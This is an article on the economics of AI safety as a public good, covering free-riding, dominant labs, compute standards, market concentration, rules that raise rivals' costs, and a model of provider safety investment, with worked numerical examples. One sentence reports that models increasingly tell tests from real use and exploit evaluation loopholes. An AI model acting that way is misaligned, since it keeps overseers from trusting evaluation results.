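# Private provision of public goods by dominant AI firms: shared safety tools, compute standards and rules set by one company

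## What is being supplied, and by whom

Private provision of a public good means that a company or person pays for something others can use without paying. In artificial intelligence (AI), these goods are mostly *safety infrastructure*, meaning tools and services that make many developers' models safer, such as test suites, misuse filters, incident reporting and security fixes. The companies most likely to pay are *frontier developers*, also called labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build AI models at or near the highest current capability. They compete for the same customers, so a lab that spends on safety often helps its competitors too. A large lab may still benefit enough to justify the spending, and its size can also let it set terms that smaller firms must accept.

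### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

A *public good* is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier cannot easily stop anyone from using. A computer chip is a private good, because one party's use leaves less for others and the owner can keep out those who do not pay. A published test suite comes close to being a public good. Once a lab has put its test questions online, any other lab can run them on its own models at no extra cost to the publisher. OpenAI released its platform for evaluating models in this way, and *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) points to a private motive for doing so, since a model that more people evaluate is likely to be more reliable.

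A *club good* is something many people can share without using it up, but whose owner can exclude outsiders. A misuse filter, for example, is a program that screens requests to a model for harmful ones, such as a request for help making a pathogen. The filter is a club good if a lab runs it on its own servers and offers it only to customers.

A *spillover* is a benefit of one firm's spending that reaches others who did not pay for it. When a lab's engineers find and fix a flaw in widely used software, rivals who run the same software install the fix and are safer at the lab's expense. A rival that expects this has a reason to leave the search for flaws to others. This is *free-riding*, benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. If the search costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five labs, no single lab will pay for it, even though it is worth $20 million to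 the five together.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led report, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect markets to under-provide safety because the company bears the cost but cannot capture most of the benefit. They also allow for an exception, which the economist Mancur Olson called a *privileged group*, in which one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. They have powerful states in mind, but the idea also applies to a large company.

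### Which safety tools a supplier can withhold

Blomquist and colleagues separate the good itself, AI that stays safe and under control, from the tools that produce it, which vary a great deal. The good is almost certainly public, since nobody can exclude a country or a rival company from the benefit of an avoided accident.

Testing protocols, good practice for handling incidents and scientific findings about safety are hard to withhold because others can easily copy them. Patents or secrecy may hold a finding back for a while, but it tends to spread in a field that usually publishes openly. A filter or monitoring service that runs on its owner's machines is easier to withhold, because the owner can switch it off for anyone. The inputs to safety work are private goods. Blomquist and colleagues count computing power, research money and specialist staff as both rival and excludable. A lab can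 therefore give away its incident procedure while keeping the engineers who know how to run it.

The authors have doubts about the label "public good", most seriously because of what they call the "safety-capability paradox". Better methods for interpreting a model's inner workings may improve oversight, but they may also help someone build a more capable and riskier system. The authors think developers can cleanly separate some safety work from capability, including monitors for harmful content, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms. They consider other work closely tied to capability: alignment research (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), improvements in reliability, and methods for overseeing systems too complex for people to check unaided. A lab that publishes work of this second kind helps its rivals improve their products. One should therefore expect a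 profit-seeking lab to share protocols freely and alignment methods much less so, whatever the social value of each.

Another doubt, a political one, is that calling safety a global public good could reduce its supply. The label might spread responsibility so widely that the leading developers escape theirs, and companies that expect to have to share their advances may invest less in making them.

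AI firms also partly choose how much to exclude others. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model this choice. Each firm restricts access up to the point where the extra profit from doing so equals the growth in users, technology and reputation that it gives up, and in their model this leaves every firm more closed than would be best for society. They also score real AI models from 0 to 1 for "publicness", giving equal weight to spare capacity, openness of access and net benefit to outsiders. OpenAI's score fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. The scores rest on rough proxies such as download counts and usage limits, so the exact values mean little, but it is not disputed that OpenAI published less as its commercial position grew stronger. The study covers whole models, but a lab faces much the same choice over a safety tool and can publish one version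 and keep the next private.

Safety tools also need upkeep, whereas Blomquist and colleagues observe that natural goods, such as clean air, do not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A test suite that worked last year may miss a dangerous capability this year, so a lab that publishes one and never updates it has supplied rather little.

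How much one firm can achieve depends on how contributions combine. For some goods, a single success is enough. If one lab finds a method for proving that a system will behave as specified, everybody can adopt it. Other goods are only as strong as their weakest supplier. If an unsafe model from any developer endangers everyone, extra care by the best-run lab does little to reduce the danger from the worst-run one. The Oxford report also describes goods that need broad, cumulative effort, including shared assessment standards. A rich and capable leader is well placed to make a single breakthrough, but it can do little about the weakest supplier unless it has some power over other developers.

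### Three meanings of "compute standard"

*Compute* is the computing power used to train, run or study AI models, often counted in arithmetic operations. A *compute standard* is an agreed or imposed rule on how compute is measured, reported or limited. The term covers three different things.

A compute standard can be a method of counting compute. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, note that estimates of training compute usually include only the final training run, not the trial runs that led up to it. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Whoever sets the standard has to decide which of these uses of compute to include in the total.

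A compute standard can also mean the amount of compute above which a developer takes on legal duties such as testing or reporting, or a cap on how much compute a developer may put into research that makes models more capable. Such a cap is one tool for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

A hypothetical case shows how the three interact. A lab uses 4 units of compute on trial runs, 6 on the final run and 5 on later refinement, and the law's threshold is 10. The lab has no obligations under the law if only the final run counts, but it is well over the threshold if all 15 units count. A cap on capability research adds another problem, because someone must decide how many of the 15 units went to capability and how many to safety. The two are entangled, which troubled Blomquist and colleagues, so the decision is hard even for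 an honest accountant.

Of the three, only the counting method looks much like an ordinary public good, because one company can devise and publish it and others can choose whether to use it. A trigger or a cap works by binding people. A company can bind itself, and perhaps those who depend on it, but it can bind its equals only with their consent or through a government. The burden of such limits may also fall unevenly. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that established firms would find it easier to comply with the limits OpenAI researchers had suggested on the use of large amounts of computing power, whatever the intentions behind them.

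### What makes a developer dominant

A *dominant developer* is a frontier developer whose market share or capability lead is large enough that its choices change what rivals do. A larger market share gives a firm more to gain from public trust in AI, and leads customers to expect its practices as the norm. A capability lead puts pressure on rivals' timetables. There is some evidence that this pressure has affected OpenAI itself. According to Korinek and Vipra, it repeatedly released updates soon after another lab's model took first place on a public ranking.

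A developer can also have power because it controls an input that others need. Many businesses build their products on a lab's model, and the lab can cut them off without anyone's agreement. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal study of how such a provider might disadvantage rivals, takes Anthropic as one of its cases. Anthropic sells model access to other businesses and also has its own programming tool, Claude Code, which the study credits with 54 percent of its segment. The study suggests that a gap in service quality could open up as Claude Code's share rises. It also records that Anthropic had included Google and Microsoft, direct competitors, among the partners in its Project Glasswing, so control of an input need not lead to shutting rivals out.

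Vipra and Korinek expect concentration, and their argument starts with costs. Training a frontier model takes a huge sum up front (they put GPT-4 at over $100 million), but serving one more customer costs little. The firm with the most customers therefore has the lowest average cost, because it spreads the cost of training over more sales. On efficiency alone, a single producer would be best, since it would avoid training several large models to do the same job.

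The fixed cost is also rising. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems has grown about 3.1-fold a year. In a simplified example, a market that yields $10 billion a year above running costs can support ten firms that each spend $1 billion on training. If the yield doubles the next year while each firm's training cost rises to $3.1 billion, the market can support six. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether training costs or revenue will grow faster, and the forecast depends on the answer.

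Firms that secured scarce chips, data and engineers early also have an advantage, and users are slow to switch. Network effects, which greatly helped social media companies, are weak here because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Korinek and Vipra instead describe an "intelligence feedback loop," in which a lab with better internal models can use them to build the next generation sooner and may pull further and further ahead.

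Korinek and Vipra's successive drafts show how unsettled the question of market concentration is. In September 2023 they saw OpenAI in a clear lead and a tendency towards natural monopoly. Their April 2024 draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected a two-tier market, with a few firms holding some market power at the top and strong competition below. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58 percent of the time, and concentration had become a risk to guard against. The forces towards concentration that they identified are real, but two years of new firms entering the market had so far outweighed them.

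### The market at the end of 2026

A few firms lead, and none is a monopolist. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, calls the model market "highly oligopolistic" but also describes leadership as contested. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and developers typically stay in that group for only a few months. This measure combines quality and price, so it can understate the lead of a lab whose best model is expensive or open only to selected partners.

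The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for model use, reports that the index was 4,558 in early 2023 and fell 54 percent over three years, which implies a level of about 2,090. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. The four largest firms still held 81 percent, down from about 95.

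Other measures of concentration give different results. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, counts the frontier models each developer released and finds a concentration index of only about 490 for 2025, roughly what twenty equal firms would produce. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships across the whole industry and finds concentration rising up to June 2026, even as the number of companies grows. Shares of use or revenue are a better guide to whether a firm gains enough from safety to pay for it, while business relationships are more useful for showing who depends on whom.

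Which firm is ahead depends on the month and the measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* covers a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* uses payment records from the billing company Ramp, whose clients are mostly American. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked which platform companies mainly use to build AI agents. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) tracks one service that sells access to many providers' models.

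| Measure | Date | Leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of model spending, 100 large companies | Reported January 2026 | OpenAI about 56% | The Decoder |
| Share of companies paying each provider | April 2026 | Anthropic 34.4%, OpenAI 32.3% | The Decoder |
| Business use through programming interfaces | Published April 2026 | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% | *The Inference Bottleneck* |
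| Main agent platform, 162 companies | August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | Marshall |
| Spending on OpenRouter | 30 November 2026 | Google ahead of Anthropic | EconoTimes |

Market positions shift less further up the supply chain. Three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for data center AI chips. The firms best able to withhold something essential may be these cloud and chip companies rather than model developers.

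"Dominant" is therefore a matter of degree. A lab can dominate programming tools and trail in chatbots, or lead in capability for a time and then lose the lead. This makes any single firm's incentive to pay for goods that everyone uses weaker than a monopolist's, and less dependable over time. But most risk management in AI remains voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a good deal still depends on what the leading companies decide.

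A firm can supply a good or govern others without doing both. A lab might publish an excellent test suite that everyone is free to ignore, or share nothing and still dictate terms to the businesses that rely on its model. Readers of any evidence on the subject, whether an economic model or a company's record, therefore need to check both whether the leading firm supplies the good and whether it makes the rules.

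## When one large firm will pay for everyone: the economic theory

The usual benchmark for whether a firm supplies too little of a public good comes from two papers that Paul Samuelson published in 1954 and 1955. With a private good such as bread, each buyer compares the price of another loaf with what it is worth to that buyer alone. Many people can use the same unit of a public good at once, so Samuelson added up what it is worth to all of them. Under what economists call the Samuelson condition, supply is right when the last unit costs as much as it is worth to its users combined.

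Samuelson was pessimistic about reaching that point. According to Hammond's history of the theory, *The Economist as Social Physician*, he saw that people can hide how much they value a good in the hope that others will pay, and he thought this defeated both markets and voluntary contributions. A government that knew everyone's valuations could achieve the efficient amount by charging each user according to its own benefit from the last unit (Lindahl taxes). But nobody can observe those valuations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out, and users who expect to be charged according to their stated valuations will understate them. A lab asked how much it values a shared misuse filter has the same reason to give a low figure.

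Critics objected that few real goods fit Samuelson's definition, since one person's use of a road or hospital can slow down another's. Samuelson agreed that he had described an extreme case and that most goods are a blend of public and private. A team that answers other firms' security reports is further from that extreme than a published test suite, because the team can answer only so many reports.

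### Olson's privileged group

In 1965, Mancur Olson asked when one member of a group would pay for a shared good even if the others paid nothing. A member gains by paying the full cost if its share of the group's total benefit is larger than the cost divided by that total benefit.

The $10 million search for software flaws, worth $4 million to each of five labs, fails this test because it costs half the total benefit and each lab receives only a fifth. If one lab instead gets $12 million in benefits and the other four get $2 million each, the large lab receives 60 percent of the total and comes out $2 million ahead after paying the full cost. Olson called such a group privileged. The four small labs benefit without paying, which he described as an exploitation of the great by the small.

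In what Olson called an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but the group is small enough that each member notices whether the others contribute. Such a group may or may not provide the good, and it needs some coordination to do so. In a very large group, nobody's contribution is noticeable, and only compulsion or a separate reward for contributors will produce the good. The handful of frontier labs could be a privileged group for a cheap test suite and an intermediate one for an expensive research program. Even in a privileged group, Olson only presumed that somebody would pay, because each member may wait, believing another will.

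Olson also noted that the first unit of a collective good usually costs the most. Trout (2025) makes a similar point about AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, listing fixed upfront costs and spillovers among the reasons frontier developers do too little safety research. A large firm matters most for goods with high upfront costs, because small contributions may never add up to enough to cover them.

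### Three firms and one tool

Whether a firm pays at all is separate from how much it buys. Suppose three firms can all use a safety tool that costs 1 per unit. Firm *i* gets a benefit of v_i ln G, where G is the total amount of the tool, v_i measures how much the firm values it, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each further unit worth less than the one before. When G units exist, a small addition is worth v_i/G per unit to the firm.

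Let the three values be 6, 2.5 and 1.5. The largest firm keeps buying as long as 6/G is above 1, so it stops at 6 units. Another unit would then be worth about 0.42 to the second firm and 0.25 to the third. Neither will pay 1 for it, so the total stays at 6. The Samuelson condition adds the three firms' benefits, and (6 + 2.5 + 1.5)/G equals 1 when G is 10. The industry would do best with 10 units but gets 6 because the largest firm ignores the tool's value to the other two.

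If the firms instead share the same total value equally, each has 3.33. No firm then wants to pay for more once the total reaches 3.33 units, so the industry gets only that amount, however the firms divide the cost. Dominance therefore raises supply from a third of the industry's best amount to 60 percent of it.

The best amount for society is larger than the best amount for the industry, because people who never buy from these firms also gain from fewer accidents and less misuse. If their benefit adds a value of 20, the best amount rises to 30, while the largest firm still provides only 6. Perfect cooperation among the firms would supply only 4 of the missing 24 units, leaving a shortfall of 20. Replacing the logarithm with another curve would change these figures but not their order, as long as each additional unit is worth less than the last.

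In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian finds the same pattern for the reliability of computer systems. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. Another party may be able to do that work at a lower cost. If the second firm could build the tool for 0.5 a unit, its ratio would be 5 against the leader's 6, so the leader would still build it, at twice the cost, unless it hired the second firm.

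Varian also considers what happens when one party moves first, which never raises supply and can reduce it. Suppose the largest of the three firms can commit to supplying nothing before the other two decide, for instance by disbanding the team that maintains the tool. The second firm will then supply 2.5 units, which gives the largest firm a benefit of 5.50 at no cost. If the largest firm had supplied 6 units itself, its net benefit would have been 4.75 (a benefit of 10.75 less a cost of 6). It therefore does better by supplying nothing, and supply falls from 6 units to 2.5.

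With these logarithmic benefits, a leader that can commit in this way keeps paying only if it values the tool at least 2.7 times as much as the runner-up. Here the ratio is 2.4, so the leader would stop paying. If labs value shared safety roughly in proportion to their market shares, the leading labs of 2026 are much too close in market share for anyone to count on the largest to pay for it.

### When one firm's money displaces another's

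Suppose a foundation now gives the three firms 2 units of the tool. The largest firm still wants 6 in total, so it cuts its own purchase to 4. The total doesn't change, and only the largest firm gains, because it buys 2 fewer units. The total would rise only if the foundation supplied more than 6 units.

In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) worked out how far this kind of displacement goes when several parties contribute out of limited budgets. They showed that there is only one equilibrium, a set of contributions that nobody wants to change given what the others contribute, and that a small transfer of wealth between contributors leaves the total supply unchanged.

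Suppose two labs each have a budget of 60 to divide between their own products and a shared tool, and each cares equally about the two (in symbols, each maximizes ln x + ln G, where x is its product spending and G is total spending on the tool). In equilibrium each gives 20, so G is 40. If 10 is moved from one budget to the other, the richer lab gives 30, the poorer gives 10, and G is still 40. A tax doesn't raise G either. If a government takes 10 from each lab and spends the 20 on the tool, each lab cuts its own contribution by 10.

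Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) set out the limits of this result in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the work that followed. The result holds only when money moves among parties that contribute both before and after the transfer. If 30 moves instead of 10, leaving budgets of 90 and 30, the poorer lab stops contributing. The richer lab then gives 45, so supply rises but remains below the efficient amount, which is still 60. In this model, concentrating wealth increases supply only when it goes far enough to make the smaller lab a free-rider.

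Faias and colleagues also describe a stranger result from Cornes and Sandler. If one party pays for all of a public good, taking a dollar from each free-rider and giving the money to that party can leave everybody better off, provided the party spends enough of it on the public good. This becomes easier as the number of free-riders grows.

There are reasons to doubt that displacement is exact. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors do not know one another's circumstances, an outside contribution can reduce private ones by less than its own amount, or by more. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, doubts that the pure model describes charity, because it implies that the share of people who give should shrink towards zero as the economy grows. People plainly give for reasons the model leaves out. A company may fit the model better than a donor does,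 but labs also publish safety tools to impress customers or attract staff, and that spending need not fall when a government institute publishes its own tool.

### The total, the best and the weakest

The discussion so far has assumed that contributions add up, but not all public goods work that way. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called a good best-shot if a single success is enough for everyone, and weakest-link if it is only as strong as the weakest contribution.

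A large firm can supply a best-shot good alone, because only the largest contribution counts and smaller efforts by the others would be wasted. With values of 6, 2.5 and 1.5, the large firm again provides 6 units, although 10 would be best for the industry. Hirshleifer expected under-provision to be worse here than when contributions add up. In Varian's simpler setting, the outcome is the same in both cases because one party provides everything. Equal firms have a further problem with a best-shot good, since each may wait for another to try, or several may pay for the same discovery.

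A large firm cannot provide a weakest-link good for everyone by itself. Suppose each of the three firms has to secure its own systems and an attacker needs only one way in, so everyone's safety equals the lowest level of effort. The third firm stops at 1.5 units, because beyond that, another unit is worth less to it than it costs. The second firm and the leader then stop at 1.5 as well, since further effort would not make them any safer. Raising the common level by one unit now requires all three to pay, at a total cost of 3, so the best level for the industry is 3.33 rather than 10.

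| What the good depends on | Supply with three equal firms | Supply with values 6, 2.5, 1.5 | Best for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3.33 | 6 | 10 |
| Best single effort | 3.33 | 6 | 10 |
| Weakest effort | 3.33 | 1.5 | 3.33 |

Equal firms supply exactly the efficient amount of the weakest-link good, and inequality cuts that supply by more than half. Dominance therefore has opposite effects on weakest-link and best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory evidence that free-riding is mildest with weakest-link goods and most severe with best-shot goods.

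The weakest-link figures assume that firms settle on the highest level they can sustain. They might settle lower, because no firm gains by moving up alone. According to Varian, a firm can remove this problem by moving first and letting the others see it, since they then have good reason to match it. A leader's example can raise the level only as far as 1.5. To go higher, the leader has to change the laggard's incentives.

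One way is for the leader to pay the weakest firm to do more. If all three firms go from 1.5 to 2.5, the leader gains about 3.07 for an extra cost of 1. The third firm gains only 0.77 for the same cost, so a payment of 0.25 would be enough to persuade it, while the second firm gains enough to take part without one. Giving the weakest firm a free security tool would have much the same effect. Either approach is cheap for the leader, but the leader has to know which firm is weakest and that firm has to want the help, so neither would work with a developer that nobody has heard of or one that sees no danger.

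The other way is to set a rule. Varian compares legal remedies and finds that when efforts add up, making the party that can prevent failures at the lowest cost liable for everyone's losses is enough. Strict liability does not work in general for a weakest-link good, so a court has to set a standard of care for everyone and hold those who fall below it liable. There can therefore be a sound public reason to want rules as well as tools, apart from any advantage to the firm that proposes them.

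### Competition and customers who care

Firms in these models pay for the tool because they use it, but a firm may also pay because its customers want it to. Bagnoli and Watts (2003), in *Selling to Socially Responsible Consumers*, study companies that tie a public good to the sale of an ordinary product, as a coffee seller might by protecting some forest for every bag sold. They find that firms provide less of the public good when the market for the product is more competitive. Firms often provide too little, though under some conditions competition for customers who value the public good leads them to provide too much.

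Bagnoli and Watts also find a general trade-off between supplying the public good efficiently and supplying the private good efficiently. If a lab can afford a large safety program because it faces little competition, its customers may be paying for the program through higher prices or worse service. The apparent argument for tolerating a dominant AI developer therefore depends on whether the safety program is worth what customers lose.

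They also find that firms favor supplying goods that consumers get satisfaction from taking part in. A lab's customers might well feel good about a well-publicized program against child exploitation, but they would probably care less about who maintains an incident database, however useful it is.

Lai, Lange and colleagues (2017), in *The Business of Business is Business*, reach a related conclusion about firms that bundle their product with a contribution to a public good. A monopolist can profit from selling the bundle. Competing firms can too, partly because bundling softens price competition between them. The motive is commercial in both cases, so the contribution should last only as long as the commercial advantage does.

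Responsible customers may be able to provide only limited support for public goods. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) show that when one conscientious buyer cuts back on a harmful product, its price falls and others buy more, which partly offsets the reduction. Even buyers who give full weight to the harm therefore buy too much. Conscientious owners may be a better source of supply. Morgan and Tumlinson (2019) find that a firm whose shareholders care about a public good can supply more of it than those shareholders would by giving separately, because the firm makes one decision for all of them.

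### Why a leader may hold back

Olson distinguished between groups whose members share a benefit and groups whose members compete for it. When people lobby for a lower property tax, another beneficiary takes nothing from them and might even help pay for the lobbying. When firms share a market, each sale one firm makes is a sale the others can't, so each would prefer the others to shrink. Firms can be in both positions at once. AI labs, for example, all gain if the public trusts AI more, but they also compete for contracts.

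A shared tool that improves rivals' products can draw customers away from the leader. Suppose that 50 cents of every dollar the smaller firms gain from the tool comes from customers they take from the leader. Their combined value is 4, so the leader loses 2 and its value falls from 6 to 4. It now supplies 4 units. The industry's best amount also falls, to 8, because part of the smaller firms' gain is only a transfer from the leader. The public's benefit is no smaller than before, and the best amount for society is 28. The leader's share of the best amount for society has dropped from a fifth to a seventh.

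Fear of a shared disaster, by contrast, gives firms a reason to supply more. Trout discusses how an AI equivalent of the 1979 American nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. The firm with the most sales has the most to lose, wherever the accident happens. But Trout also describes a race for market share that firms may see as a matter of survival, and a firm in that position may care little about the industry's reputation some years from now.

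### Why a leader may prefer rules to tools

A leader that supplies a tool pays for everyone, but if it can obtain a *common rule* that binds every developer equally, the others have to pay as well. Comparing four ways of paying for the tool in the three-firm example shows how much this can matter. Each firm's entry is its benefit minus what it pays, and outsiders are not counted.

| Arrangement | Units | Firm valuing 6 | Firm valuing 2.5 | Firm valuing 1.5 | Industry total |
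|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pays alone | 6 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 2.69 | 11.92 |
| All pay in proportion to value | 10 | 7.82 | 3.26 | 1.95 | 13.03 |
| All pay the same | 10 | 10.48 | 2.42 | 0.12 | 13.03 |
| Leader buys 6, all share the next 4 by value | 10 | 5.42 | 4.76 | 2.85 | 13.03 |

Equal payments make the industry as a whole better off, but they more than double the leader's gain and leave the smallest firm with almost nothing. The two small firms also do worse under proportional payments than by riding free, even though such payments sound fair. Only the last arrangement leaves all three firms better off than before. The leader buys its 6 units as before, and the smaller firms contribute 25 and 15 percent of the cost of the extra units. This resembles the matching schemes that Faias and colleagues review, in which parties subsidize one another's contributions. It also depends on the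 small firms admitting what the tool is worth to them, which Samuelson saw as the problem.

So a leader can favor an efficient rule because it shifts costs to others. It may also favor a rule because it hurts competitors. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) contrasted the strategy of raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to reduce rivals' revenue and drive them out, losing money while the price cuts last. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, in the AEI Journal on Government and Society, describes as classic a case in which the aluminum producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from its competitors, although Alcoa bought no power from those utilities itself.

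Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, argue that raising rivals' costs is attractive because the threat is credible, the rival need not leave the market, and the firm does not necessarily need classical market power. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, add that the strategy can be profitable immediately, whereas predation is profitable only later, if at all.

A safety rule can have this effect even when its wording is the same for every firm. Suppose that compliance costs every firm 5 a year, because large and small firms need much the same paperwork and testing staff. That is 5 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of 100 and 50 percent for a firm with revenue of 10. If both normally keep a fifth of revenue as profit, the large firm's profit falls from 20 to 15, while the small firm goes from a profit of 2 to a loss of 3 and probably closes.

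So far the rule has cost the large firm 5. Suppose five such small firms, with combined revenue of 50, all close. If the large firm picks up half of that revenue at its usual margin, it earns back the 5. If it picks up more, or if extra customers cost it very little to serve, as is typical of AI models, it profits from the rule even though it also has to comply.

Hviid and Olczak note that the traditional literature concentrates on variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. When a rival's variable costs go up, it usually raises its price, and the leader can then raise its own while the rival stays in business. A higher fixed cost gives a surviving rival no such reason to charge more. Instead, it determines which firms survive and which never enter the market. This effect is harder to see because nobody counts the companies that were never founded.

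An observer can't tell from any of this why a particular lab supports a particular rule, because a lab worried about the weakest link and a lab hoping to be rid of small competitors might well back the same bill. But they should act differently on the cost of compliance. The worried lab wants the laggards to comply, so it has reason to give them tools that cut the cost from 5 to 1, or to accept lighter duties for firms whose models pose little danger. The lab that wants fewer competitors has reason to resist both.

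### Leaders, coercion and small groups

Scholars of international relations have argued over much the same problem among states for half a century. The economist Charles Kindleberger held that a stable, open world economy is a public good in Olson's sense, and that it will be undersupplied unless one dominant state has the interest and the means to provide it. Britain did so in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth. Kindleberger's argument became known as hegemonic stability theory. A dominant lab that maintains the industry's tests and takes the lead in reporting incidents would play the same role on a smaller scale.

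Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, replied that the theory contains two different kinds of leader. A benevolent leader pays for order and lets the others ride free, while a coercive one uses its strength to make them contribute. In the three-firm example, the benevolent leader buys 6 units alone and the small firms benefit. The coercive leader imposes equal payments and can truthfully say that supply has risen to 10, but the small firms are worse off. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, a later paper on hierarchy among states, treats both of Snidal's types, including the benevolent leader, as forms of hierarchical rule.

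Other critics questioned whether the leader supplies a public good at all. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* lists three assumptions that critics attack: that the leader will want free trade, that free trade is a public good, and that only something like a privileged group can supply it. The objection to the second applies directly to AI. A state can close its market to a country that displeases it. Similarly, a lab that supplies a club good, such as a filter on its own servers, can coerce others by threatening to cut off access, which the publisher of a test suite cannot do. Unlike a dominant state, though, a lab is subject to courts and a government, to which its customers and rivals can complain.

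Snidal also objected that the theory assumes the followers cannot act together. A small group may manage without a leader. Suppose the three equal firms from earlier, each with a value of 3.33, face the same choice every year. If each pays a third of the industry's best amount, they supply 10 units and each nets 4.34. A firm that stops paying while the others continue nets 6.32 that year. If cooperation then collapses for good and the firms share the cost of 3.33 units, it nets only 2.90 in each later year. Cheating gains the firm 1.98 once and loses it 1.44 every year afterwards, so it is no better off cheating as long as it values next year's returns at least 58 percent as much as this year's.

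Three equal firms that cooperate supply 10 units, more than the 6 that a dominant firm would buy on its own. To keep cooperating, they must be able to see who has paid and must expect to deal with each other again. A lab that thinks this year's race will settle the market for good, or that it may not be among the leaders next year, gives the future much less weight than cooperation requires.

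## Models of a provider that sells safety to many customers

The firms in the three-firm example could not charge one another for the safety tool, but a lab that sells access to its model can charge its customers for safety. If it trains the model not to give unqualified legal advice, every business that builds on the model benefits, and the lab can recover some of that benefit through its fees. Such training is a club good, since only paying customers get it. Tsoy (2026) works out how much of it a profit-seeking provider will supply in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*.

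### How Tsoy's model works

Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with travelers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may misstate the terms for canceling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. One provider supplies the underlying model, and events unfold in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. The provider bargains with each agency separately over the fee for using it.
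3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell, and prices depend on what they all sell.

Every player anticipates the later stages. Only the agencies pay for accidents, so the provider's sole reason to invest in safety is that a safer model earns higher fees.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is c = a + b/N^β. N is the total safety of the agency's chatbot, measured in units of useful training data. It equals k + n^ρ, where n is the provider's contribution and k is the agency's. With perfect training, the cost would be a. The term b is the extra cost of accidents when N is 1, which is the model's safety before any additional training, and β sets how fast that extra cost falls as N grows. Tsoy takes the form of this equation from research on how model errors fall as training data grows.

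The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, is the transferability of the provider's data, meaning how well general training serves an agency's particular needs. If ρ is 0.5, a provider level of 4 is worth 2 units (√4) to each agency, and a level of 16 is worth 4. The provider pays once for each unit above its starting level of 1, and every agency benefits. An agency's own data suits its needs better but doesn't help anyone else.

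The fee can be token-based, charged on every token (the short chunk of text in which providers measure use), or a subscription, which covers the running cost of each token and adds a fixed sum. A token fee above running cost makes each sale more expensive for the agency, so the agency sells less. The fixed sum in a subscription does not have this effect.

### Customers cut back, but safety does not fall

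Suppose accidents cost an agency 100/N in lost profit, where N is the agency's own units of data plus the number of units the provider's training is worth. Each unit of its own data costs 1. One more unit saves about 100/N², so the agency adds data until N reaches 10, where the saving equals the cost. If the provider's training is worth 2 units, the agency adds 8, and if it is worth 4, the agency adds 6, so the total is 10 in both cases.

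Bergstrom, Blume and Varian found the same displacement among people who contribute to a public good. Tsoy proves that when the provider does more safety work, customers reduce their own by at most the same amount, so total safety never falls.

### A worked example with eight customers

In Tsoy's bargaining stage, the provider and a customer divide what they gain from a deal compared with having none. The provider's bargaining power, φ, is its share of that gain. With subscription fees, and as long as customers still add data of their own, the provider chooses

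n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where m is the number of customers and λ and λ_p are what a unit of data costs a customer and the provider. To find the level that maximizes the combined profit of the provider and its customers, set φ to 1.

With eight customers, transferability of 0.5, equal data costs and bargaining power of 0.5, the provider chooses (8 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 4. The industry optimum is (8 × 0.5)² = 16.

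Going from 4 to 16 would cost the provider 12. Each of the eight customers could then use 2 fewer units of its own data, which would save them 16 in total, so the industry would gain 4. But the provider would recover only half of that saving in higher fees, so it would lose 4. The customers would gain by paying it to do the extra work. Tsoy sees a collective-action problem, because each customer bargains alone and after the provider has spent the money.

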